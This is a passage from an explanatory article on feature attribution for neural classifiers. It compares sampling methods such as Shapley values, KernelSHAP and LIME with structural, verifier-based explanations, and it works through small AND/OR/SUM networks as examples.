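# Explaining a neural classifier's decisions: attribution by sampling and explanation by structure

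## What it means to explain a classifier's decision

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts emails, a hospital's classifier may sort scans, and a bank's may sort loan applications into those it accepts and those it rejects. Many classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer writing rules by hand, adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, often millions or billions, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Anyone who has the network can read all of these numbers, but a loan applicant still couldn't learn from them why the application succeeded.

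Researchers have two broad ways to explain a classifier's decision. One is to run the network on many altered versions of the input and use the outputs to estimate how much each part of the input mattered. The other is to work out from the network's parameters how it produces its output. The two approaches use different evidence and often answer different questions, so a fair comparison has to start by identifying which question each one answers.

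### From an input to a decision

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. An input feature is one part of that input, such as a pixel or patch of an image, a word in a sentence, or a column in a table. Researchers also use "features" to refer to things inside a network, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as the basic units of what the network represents in its internal activity. Calling these "internal features" avoids confusing them with input features.

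The network's building block is the unit, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe in two steps. The unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the results and adds one more number, the bias:

z = b + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

The unit then passes z through a simple non-linear function. Perhaps the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For example, if a unit has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 1 and 1 give z = 1 and an output of 1. Inputs of 1 and 0 give z = 0 and an output of 0. Inputs of 0 and 0 give z = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

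Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear step, there would be little to explain, because any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, in which each input feature would contribute its value times a fixed weight, regardless of the other features. With ReLU, raising one input may have no effect until another input has raised the sum above zero.

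A classifier that only accepts or rejects computes a single score and accepts when that score is above a threshold, which a person has to choose. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. The higher threshold makes sense if losing a legitimate email is worse than letting some spam through. Changing the threshold changes neither the network nor its scores. Explaining why the filter caught an email therefore requires explaining both the email's score and the threshold, which a person chose outside the network.

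### What "why was this accepted?" can mean

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems, which Liao and other collaborators built from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. "Why", "Why not", "How to be that" and "How to still be this" are separate categories in it, and different methods suit each. For a loan application that a classifier accepted, "why?" can mean at least five things:

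- How much did each input feature contribute to the score? The answer is a list of numbers, perhaps a large positive one for income and a small negative one for debts. In an additive attribution the numbers sum to the difference between this input's score and a reference score. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, are the best-known way to compute one.
- Which input features guarantee the result? The answer is a set, such as income and years in the job, whose values secure acceptance whatever the rest of the form contains. A minimal set of this kind is a sufficient set, or abductive explanation.
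- What change would reverse the decision? The answer is an altered input, or a list of the features to alter.
- Which internal computation produced it? The answer names parts of the network and the connections between them, which researchers call a circuit.
- How often does the classifier accept inputs like this one? The answer is a probability, and it means something only once somebody has said which inputs count and how likely each of them is.

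The first question concerns the score, while the second and third concern the decision, meaning which side of the threshold the score falls on. Everyday language blurs these questions. Liao and Varshney's table of methods pairs the "Why" question both with methods that weigh each feature and with those that find a rule guaranteeing the prediction. The formal literature is stricter. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), for example, assigns "why this?" to abductive explanations and "why not something else?" to contrastive ones.

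Two explanations of the same decision can both be correct and still disagree. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, show this with a toy program that rates film reviews. The program gives 0.9 to any review containing "very good". Failing that, it gives 0.7 for "nice"; failing that, 0.6 for "good"; and otherwise 0. A review that contains "nice" and "good" but not "very good" therefore gets 0.7. A method that looks for a minimal sufficient set returns only "nice", because that word is enough for the 0.7. A method that divides credit among the words also includes "good", because if "nice" is removed, "good" keeps the score at 0.6 instead of 0. Camburu and colleagues used a hand-written program, whose workings are known, so the disagreement can't be attributed to a method that misrepresented the model.

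Any claim about a feature's contribution also needs a comparison. This is usually with a baseline, a reference input or distribution of inputs whose values replace those of the features that a method treats as absent. Camburu and colleagues describe it as an input that carries no information, such as a list of zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, list others, including the average of the data, a random draw from the training examples and a blurred copy of the image. The classifier's weights don't determine which baseline is right. An applicant with exactly the average income gets no credit for income if the baseline is the average applicant, but may get a great deal if the baseline is an applicant with no income. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want studies to report the baseline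 along with the attributions. A guarantee doesn't need a baseline, but it does need a specified range of values that the remaining features may take.

### Two kinds of evidence

Sampling and structural explanation differ in the evidence they use. Sampling runs the network on chosen or random inputs and generalises from the outputs to untested inputs. Structural explanation derives its answer from the weights and the computation they define.

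*Competing with sampling*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, treats this as the difference between induction and deduction. It argues that a sample can show that a network's average output is high, and hence that there is some reason for this, without revealing anything about that reason. This slightly understates what sampling can show. Someone who changes one input feature at a time and finds that the score falls only when income changes has learned something about the reason, though not how the network computes the score. Sampling also requires much less access to the model. Bereska and Gavves note that methods using only inputs and outputs work on any model, including proprietary ones whose weights outsiders can't see.

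The form of an explanation doesn't reliably show what kind of evidence supports it. An additive attribution, which lists each input feature's contribution to the output, often comes from sampling, but it can also rest on structural evidence. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values with the techniques of a verifier, a program that proves or refutes a statement about a network's output for every input in a given region. The algorithm sets a lower and an upper bound on each feature's contribution and narrows them until they meet, although in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

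Circuit explanations are closer to the border between sampling and structure. Researchers who trace circuits look inside the network, but generally while running it on a set of examples. Their explanations still count as structural because they draw on the internal computation as well as on outputs. In a later essay, ARC applies a much stricter test, which forbids assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, for the network or any part of it. By that test, a correlation between two units across 100 inputs is no evidence that they correlate in general. ARC calls methods that pass "mechanistic", and admits that it has no clear definition of the word.

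### How far a sample can be trusted

The distinction hardly matters for a very small network, because one can run every possible input. But thirty yes-or-no input features make just over a billion possible inputs, and a hundred make more than any computer could run, so one has to rely on a sample.

How accurately a sample estimates the average output depends on its size, m. If the outputs have standard deviation σ, averaging m independent outputs divides the variance by m, so the typical error of the average is σ/√m. If the output is either accept or reject, and the classifier accepts a share p of inputs, σ is √(p(1−p)) and the typical error is √(p(1−p)/m). San José State University's *Inference for a Proportion* gives this as the standard error of a proportion and adds the rule of thumb that, in large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth.

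Suppose a classifier accepts exactly half of all inputs, and an analyst who doesn't know this estimates the share by running 100 random inputs. The standard error is √(0.25/100), or 0.05, so the estimate will usually fall between 40% and 60%. Running 400 inputs narrows the range to between 45% and 55%, and getting within one percentage point takes 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so an error of size ε requires on the order of 1/ε² samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use that amount of sampling as the standard that a rival method has to beat.

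This standard is demanding because the number of input features does not appear in the formula. Four hundred random inputs estimate the acceptance rate of a classifier that takes a million pixels as precisely as that of one that takes ten columns. The same arithmetic applies to a single feature's contribution when a method estimates it as an average over random alterations.

The formula assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs of interest. Four hundred applications from one city give the acceptance rate for that city, but not necessarily for others. The formula also describes only an average, and even if that average is accurate, the classifier could behave in almost any way on a particular untested input.

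### Three small networks: AND, OR and SUM

Networks small enough to check by hand make good test cases for both approaches. The three below each take two inputs, x1 and x2, which can be 0 or 1, and accept when the score exceeds 0.75. They draw on two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Jurafsky and Martin use the same pair, h1 and h2, to compute XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. They compute it with the score h1 − 2h2. A single unit that separates accepted from rejected inputs with one straight line can't compute XOR. The three test networks use other weights on h1 and h2.

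| Network | Weight on h1 | Weight on h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| OR | 1 | −1 | ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 · ReLU(x1 + x2) |

For OR on the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the network accepts. The remaining values follow from the same calculation.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | AND | OR | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
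| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, reject | 0, reject | 0, reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, reject | 1, accept | 0.5, reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, reject | 1, accept | 0.5, reject |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, accept | 1, accept | 1, accept |

AND and SUM make the same decision on every input, but their scores differ when exactly one input is 1. Someone who sees only "accept" or "reject" therefore cannot tell the two networks apart, however many inputs they test. Someone who sees the scores can tell them apart with one run, on (0, 1) or (1, 0), and someone who has the weights can do so without running either network.

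Whether AND and SUM agree also depends on the threshold. They agree at any threshold from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. At 0.4, SUM accepts three of the four inputs, as OR does, while AND still accepts only (1, 1).

The AND, OR and SUM networks all score 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on (0, 0). An analyst can't tell from these two runs whether the networks accept (1, 1) for different reasons, and has to look at the mixed inputs or the weights.

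## Attribution by sampling: how much each input contributed

Attribution by sampling generalizes the test on mixed inputs. An analyst runs the classifier on many inputs that combine values from the input being explained with values from a baseline, then reduces the scores to one number per input feature.

Attribution by sampling needs only inputs and scores, so it works on any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. The best-known version, the Shapley value, is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions for dividing a total fairly. The estimates are averages over random samples, so an analyst can use ordinary statistics to work out how large their errors are likely to be.

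### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a classifier, the players are the input features. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their actual values while the rest take values from the baseline, and the value function v(S) is the score that results. Adding feature i to the coalition changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted sum of these changes:

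φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all n features, exactly the members of S come before i. So if the features join one at a time in random order, φi is the average change in the score when i joins.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list the four conditions, or axioms, behind the formula:

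- Efficiency: the values of all the features sum to the score on the actual input minus the score when every feature is absent.
- Symmetry: two features that change the score of every coalition by the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, each feature's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

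Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four conditions. For people who want all four, this is an advantage over a formula that someone chose because its results looked sensible. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) points out that some machine learning applications don't need the efficiency condition. Dropping it allows a wider family of rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight.

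### Choosing what replaces an absent feature

The axioms don't determine v. A network needs a number in every input position, so nobody can simply delete a feature, and an analyst has to choose what to put in its place. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, set out the usual options:

| Value function | What replaces the absent features |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The values in one fixed input, such as all zeros |
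| Marginal | Values from a background dataset, whatever the present features are; v(S) is the average score |
| Conditional | Values from inputs that share the present features' actual values; v(S) is again the average score |

The marginal and conditional versions differ when features depend on each other. Suppose a classifier's score is x1, and half the inputs in the data are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), so x2 always equals x1. On the input (1, 1), the marginal value function gives x1 a Shapley value of 0.5 and x2 a value of 0. The conditional one gives each of them 0.25, because anyone who knows that x2 is 1 can predict the score. The marginal version describes which features the classifier uses, and the conditional version describes which features help predict its output.

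The marginal version runs the classifier on combinations that may never occur, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. The conditional version avoids such combinations, but the analyst has to know how the features depend on each other, which is often harder to estimate than the attribution itself. Mayer and Wüthrich note that sampling tools usually use the marginal version because it takes less computation, while TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, is based on a conditional version. Sampling tools and TreeSHAP can therefore give different numbers for the same model even when both work correctly.

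Image classifiers have a related problem, since a photograph with a third of its patches blanked out resembles nothing in the training data. In *Salvage*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their classifier on masked images for another 50 passes through the data before explaining it. This should make its scores on masked images more meaningful, but the explanation then applies to the retrained classifier rather than the original.

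For AND, OR and SUM on the input (1, 1), the arithmetic is short. With an all-zero baseline, v(∅) is 0 and v({x1, x2}) is 1 in all three networks. The score with only one feature present is 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 0.5 for SUM. Feature x1 joins first in half the orders and second in the other half, which gives

- AND: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5
- OR: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5
- SUM: ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

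and the same for x2. The three networks get identical attributions, and they had to: each treats its two inputs alike, so symmetry requires equal values, and efficiency requires the values to sum to 1.

Now suppose that the background consists of the four possible inputs, all equally likely. With both features absent, the average score is 0.25 for AND, 0.75 for OR and 0.5 for SUM. With one feature fixed at 1 and the other random, it is 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The Shapley values become

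- AND: ½(0.5 − 0.25) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.375
- OR: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.125
- SUM: ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.25

The attributions now differ, because a score of 1 is unusual for AND and ordinary for OR. If a service reveals only its decisions, the analyst can still score "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0. SUM then gets the same attribution as AND, 0.375 per feature, because they make the same decision on every input.

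### Permutation sampling

An exact calculation for 64 features involves 2^64 coalitions, or more than 10^19. Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random selection of them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, who use it to decide which sentences to cut from a language model's prompt, give it as a short algorithm. Applied to a classifier, it goes as follows:

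1. Set every feature to its baseline value and record the score.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time in that order, run the network after each switch, and credit the feature with the change in the score.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for M random orders and average each feature's credits.

For AND with a zero baseline, adding x1 before x2 gives x1 a credit of 0 and x2 a credit of 1, and the reverse order swaps these credits. Each feature's average credit approaches 0.5 over many orders. For SUM, each feature gets a credit of 0.5 in every order, so a single order gives the exact answer. The credits in any order add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders the analyst draws.

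### KernelSHAP and LIME: attribution by regression

In permutation sampling, each run of the network affects the credits of at most two features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every run to estimate all the features' values at once. The analyst draws random coalitions, records the score for each, and looks for the additive formula that best predicts those scores:

v(S) ≈ φ0 + the sum of φi over the features i in S

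The fit is a weighted least-squares regression, meaning that it minimises the weighted sum of the squared prediction errors. The weight of a coalition is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, for example, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each coalition of two has a weight of 0.125. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and to the full one, so KernelSHAP requires an exact fit for those two: φ0 must equal v(∅), and φ0 plus all the other coefficients must equal the score on the actual input. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on every coalition with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice the analyst uses a random selection, usually drawing each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight.

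For AND with a zero baseline, both single-feature coalitions score 0, and the coefficients must sum to 1. The best fit is 0.5 for each coefficient, which predicts a score of 0.5 for both coalitions, too high by 0.5. For OR, both coalitions score 1 and the best fit is again 0.5 for each coefficient, so the predictions are too low by 0.5. For SUM, the fit is perfect. The prediction errors from KernelSHAP's runs are therefore enough to distinguish the three networks, but the list of coefficients omits these errors.

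PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, recovers some of the information about interactions that Shapley values lose by adding terms to the regression for pairs or larger groups of features. With a term for the pair, AND gets coefficients of 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the two together, while OR gets 1, 1 and −1. Adding half of the pair's coefficient to each input's own coefficient gives the Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases. From the coefficients before this step, an analyst can show that AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one, without seeing any weights. The difficulty is that the regression needs at least as many runs as terms, and 64 features form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

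LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also fits a linear formula to the scores of altered inputs, but it is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour close to one input:

1. Divide the input into parts that can be on or off, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Draw random patterns of on and off, and run the classifier on the altered input that each pattern produces.
3. Weight each altered input by its similarity to the original, so that inputs with few parts off count most.
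4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of parts in it small, and report its coefficients.

The analyst chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the results can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose the analyst runs all four patterns on each of the three networks, fits without a penalty, and reduces a pattern's weight by a factor of ten for each feature that is off. On (1, 1), LIME then gives each feature a coefficient of 0.91 for AND, 0.09 for OR and 0.5 for SUM. With equal weights for all four patterns, the coefficients are 0.5 for all three networks. The steeper weighting separates the networks because it emphasizes patterns near (1, 1), where turning off either input changes AND's score but not OR's. But AND's two coefficients then sum to 1.82, although its score is only 1 above the baseline score, so they aren't shares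 of that difference.

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients are also common. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with its baseline value and measures how far the score falls. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature along the way, and multiplies the total by the change in that feature. It requires more access than the other methods because it needs gradients, which most commercial services don't expose.

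| Value for each feature on (1, 1) | AND | OR | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, uniformly random background | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| LIME, tenfold drop in weight per feature | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion gives both of OR's inputs a value of 0, though the network would reject if both were absent. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in text: when two sentences carry the same information, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both get values near zero. Shapley values avoid this because they also count the coalitions in which the other sentence is already missing. Occlusion, however, needs only one run per feature plus one for the original input, and for AND and OR it correctly describes what happens when a single input changes.

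### The price of precision

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of permutation sampling. If every v(S) lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimates for all n features are within

B√(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

of the true Shapley values after M random orders. (Their theorem has a further term for cases where a second model approximates v, which is zero when the analyst runs the classifier itself.) The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random quantities with a limited range. Each credit lies between −B and B, so the average of M independent credits is unlikely to be far from its expected value. The n inside the logarithm allows for the chance that any one of the n estimates goes wrong.

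With 64 features, such as the squares of an 8 × 8 grid over an image, B = 1 and 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 1,570 orders. Each order takes 64 runs of the network, for a total of about 100,000 runs. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 157,000 orders, or 10 million runs. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs, as it does for a simple acceptance rate, but the number of features matters more here. With 1,000 features, an error of at most 0.1 requires only about 2,120 orders, but each order takes 1,000 runs, for a total of about 2.1 million.

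Using a background dataset can further increase the number of runs. If the dataset has 100 rows and the analyst averages over all of them for every coalition, each value of v takes 100 runs. Drawing one row at random for each order avoids this increase. The credits then vary more from order to order, but they stay between −B and B, so the bound still holds.

This worst-case guarantee holds for every classifier whose scores stay in the range, and most classifiers need fewer runs. For AND with a zero baseline, each credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so after 100 orders the standard error is 0.05 and the estimate will usually be within 0.1 of the truth, compared with a bound of 0.30. For SUM, the bound is also 0.30, but the actual error is zero.

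Analysts can therefore do better by measuring the spread of the credits in their own sample. Mayer and Wüthrich derived the formula for KernelSHAP, whose coefficients come from a regression. They showed that the errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows and shrink with the square root of its size. They tested the formula on an example with four features, repeating the estimation 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536 coalitions. The predicted errors closely matched the observed ones even at 256, but this was an easy test, because four features make only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Boetius and colleagues point out that a single run of an estimator gives no indication of its variance. This is true of a run that returns only the estimates, but analysts who also keep the data from the run can use them to estimate the error.

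### Getting more from each run

Paired sampling is a simple way to improve KernelSHAP. Whenever the analyst samples a coalition of features, they also sample its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Researchers knew for years that this helps but did not fully understand why. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values when features interact only in pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues then proved that, for any classifier, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a paired regression that includes a term for every pair of features. With 64 features, it therefore matches the accuracy of the larger regression without fitting the 2,016 additional terms.

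Pairing doesn't always improve the estimates. Li and colleagues studied an "unbiased" variant of KernelSHAP, which replaces the regression with a weighted average. They proved that pairing reduces this variant's error if the product of a coalition's score and its complement's score is positive on average. This holds for an acceptance probability, which can't be negative. When scores can have either sign, pairing can make the estimates worse, as it did in some of their experiments.

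LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how strongly the fit of KernelSHAP's regression depends on each one. This makes the sample less likely to miss influential coalitions. *RelShap* (2026) describes the resulting rule as choosing a coalition size with roughly equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. Standard KernelSHAP favors very small and very large coalitions. With 64 features, it draws coalitions of one feature about 16 times as often as coalitions of 32.

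Theoretical work from 2026 gives sample sizes for both methods, but with different guarantees. Li and colleagues bound the combined error, the square root of the sum of the features' squared errors. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, calculate how large a sample must be before the usual variance formula estimates the error well. Fumagalli and colleagues restate an earlier guarantee by Musco and Witter about how well the regression fits.

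| Method | What the theory guarantees | Order of the number of coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, standard or leverage sampling | Combined error below ε, with probability 1 − δ | n log n · log(1/δ) / ε² |
| KernelSHAP | The variance formula describes the error well | n log⁴ n |
| LeverageSHAP | The variance formula describes the error well | n log² n |
| LeverageSHAP | Squared prediction error at most 1 + ε times that of the best additive fit, with probability 1 − δ | n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) |

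These are rates of growth, and the constants in front of them can be large. Still, the number of runs needs to grow only a little faster than the number of features, even though each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. It is less clear from the theory which sampling scheme is better. Li and colleagues' upper limit for the unbiased variant is nine times higher with leverage sampling than with standard sampling, whereas Liu and colleagues' result for the regression favours LeverageSHAP. Li and colleagues also show that a compromise between the two schemes removes the factor of log n from their limit.

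Other improvements rely on predicting part of the score in advance. If every coalition scores close to 0.9, an estimator based on weighted averages mostly multiplies random weights by 0.9, which adds noise but no information about the features. Li and colleagues' algorithm, Adalina, subtracts a running average of the scores to remove this noise. Liu and colleagues extend the idea with a simple model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. They fit a first version to a small pilot sample, which they also use to decide which coalitions to draw next. They then use the main sample to refit the model and correct its errors. In their experiments, this gave lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of runs.

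### Why exact values are hard to compute

All these methods approximate Shapley values because computing them exactly is #P-hard for neural networks in general. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as finding how many of the 2^n ways of assigning true or false to n variables make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for #P-hard problems.

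By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values on any input sum to that input's score minus the average score. If a network's score is always 0 or 1 and the background is uniformly random, the average score is the share of all inputs that the network accepts. Anyone who had the exact Shapley values for one input could therefore run the network once on that input, subtract the sum of the values from its score, and work out how many inputs the network accepts. For AND on (1, 1), the values sum to 0.75, so the average score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the network accepts one input in four. For OR on the same input, they sum to 0.25, so it accepts three in four. Since units like those in AND and OR can be combined to represent any logical formula, a fast method for computing exact Shapley values would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any formula.

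This result concerns the worst case. Attributions are easy to compute for a network that computes a weighted sum, however many inputs it has, because each feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. A trained network may be almost as simple over large parts of its input space, and a method that can detect those parts doesn't have to examine every coalition in them.

### Verified SHAP: exact values from the weights

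Verified SHAP, Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, uses this possibility. Earlier work had applied verifiers to other kinds of explanation, such as sufficient sets. Shapley values are harder for a verifier because they are averages over an exponential number of cases. The algorithm handles them in groups:

1. Put all the coalitions that lack feature i into one group. Represent the presence of every other feature by a number that may lie anywhere between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).
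2. Propagate these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper limit on feature i's contribution to any coalition in the group.
3. Multiply both limits by the group's total Shapley weight and add up the results for all groups, which gives a lower and an upper bound on φi.
4. Split a group in two by choosing another feature and separating the coalitions that contain it from those that don't. Return to step 2.

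In step 3, a group's weight is 1/[(s + 1) · C(s, r)], where s is the number of features whose presence or absence has been settled by the splits so far, and r is the number of those that are present. The algorithm therefore never has to list the coalitions in a group. A group whose two limits meet needs no further splitting, even if it contains billions of coalitions.

OR again serves as an example, with the input (1, 1), a zero baseline and feature x2. At first there is one group, in which x1 may be anywhere between 0 and 1. If x2 is present, h1 lies between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so the score h1 − h2 lies between 0 and 2. If x2 is absent, the score lies between 0 and 1. The contribution of x2, the difference between these scores, therefore lies between −1 and 2, which is correct but not very helpful. Splitting the group by whether x1 is present gives exact contributions. When x1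 is present, adding x2 leaves the score at 1, a contribution of 0, and when x1 is absent, adding x2 raises the score from 0 to 1, a contribution of 1. Each group has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value is exactly 0.5.

The first limits were so loose because simple intervals don't account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. With x2 present, h1 is 1 + x1 and h2 is x1, so their difference is always 1. Boetius and colleagues instead bound the network's output by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves many such relationships. For a purely linear model, this method gives the exact answer without splitting.

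Boetius and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using a zero baseline. The algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although there are 2^64 coalitions. After 25 seconds the bounds were already tight enough to show the pattern. Boetius and colleagues explain that the algorithm could detect large groups of coalitions on which the score was constant. The zero baseline probably helped, because it is black, like most of an MNIST image, so switching a black square on or off changes nothing.

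Networks trained on tabular data were harder. For each dataset, Boetius and colleagues explained ten inputs with a marginal value function and a background of 100 rows, and stopped after 600 seconds. They compared the results with a program that runs through every coalition. The table gives median times, and its last column shows how long the algorithm took to bound every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output.

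| Dataset | Input features | Every coalition | Verified SHAP, exact | Verified SHAP, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German (credit) | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 25 s | 17 s |
| Default | 23 | Out of memory | 133 s | 127 s |
| Auto | 25 | Out of memory | 316 s | 81 s |
| Steel | 27 | Out of memory | Not reached | 37 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | Not reached | 49 s |
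| Annealing | 38 | Out of memory | Not reached | 269 s |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | Not reached | 13 s |

The algorithm failed to produce tight bounds on three more datasets, Hepatitis C (28 features), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The difficulty depends on how much the network's behaviour changes from one coalition to another, not on the number of coalitions or the size of the network. The algorithm could manage 2^64 coalitions on MNIST but not 2^28 on Hepatitis C. The Hepatitis C network has only two hidden layers of eight units each, while on the Mushroom data the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, in networks of up to 32,768 hidden units. Wide initial bounds are an early sign of difficulty, because they usually mean that the algorithm will need many splits.

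With exact values, researchers can also check the sampling estimators on networks previously too large for such a test. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP, in line with earlier results on smaller problems. TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to the sampled scores and then corrects their errors, was accurate on some datasets and poor on others. Earlier tests with many features had used classifiers made of decision trees. Fumagalli and colleagues note that such tests favour tree-based estimators, so good results on them were weak evidence of how well those estimators work on neural networks.

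On Mushroom, Default and Auto, none of the sampling estimators reached Verified SHAP's accuracy before running out of memory on the same hardware. A single run of an estimator was much faster than Verified SHAP, but Boetius and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP 100 times to see how much its results varied. Those 100 runs took longer than the exact calculation on Mushroom (346 seconds) and Auto (351 seconds), and slightly less time on Default (123 seconds). This comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because Mayer and Wüthrich's formula can estimate the error from a single run. Sampling is still the faster choice for someone who only needs to know which features matter most, and it is the only choice when the weights are secret.

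Verified SHAP uses the network's structure as evidence, but it still returns an additive attribution. Given AND, OR and SUM with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, it would return 0.5 for every feature of all three networks, as permutation sampling would after enough orders. Computing contributions precisely doesn't ensure that a list of contributions describes the network well, and there are proofs that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features a decision depends on.

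## Logical explanation: which inputs guarantee the decision

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a patient, and an explanation names the patient's skin lesions as the only reason. If people with the same lesions but a different skin tone get a different diagnosis, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses this example to argue that explanations in high-risk settings need to be proved correct.

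On this view, the explanation should be a sufficient set, meaning a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision. One counterexample refutes such a guarantee, and test runs that agree with it prove it only if they cover every case.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Write f(x) for the classifier's decision on the input x. A set S of input features guarantees this decision if

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed input x′ that agrees with x on all the features in S

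*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the strict version of this definition, in which each feature outside S may take any value in its range. The set of all features always guarantees the decision but explains nothing, so a sufficient set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

A minimal sufficient set can be larger than another sufficient set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with three inputs, where {x2, x3} and {x1} are both sufficient. The set {x2, x3} is minimal because neither x2 nor x3 is sufficient alone, although {x1} is smaller.

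A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values someone could change, leaving all the others alone, to get a different decision. On the input (1, 1), with a threshold of 0.75, the three small networks have these explanations:

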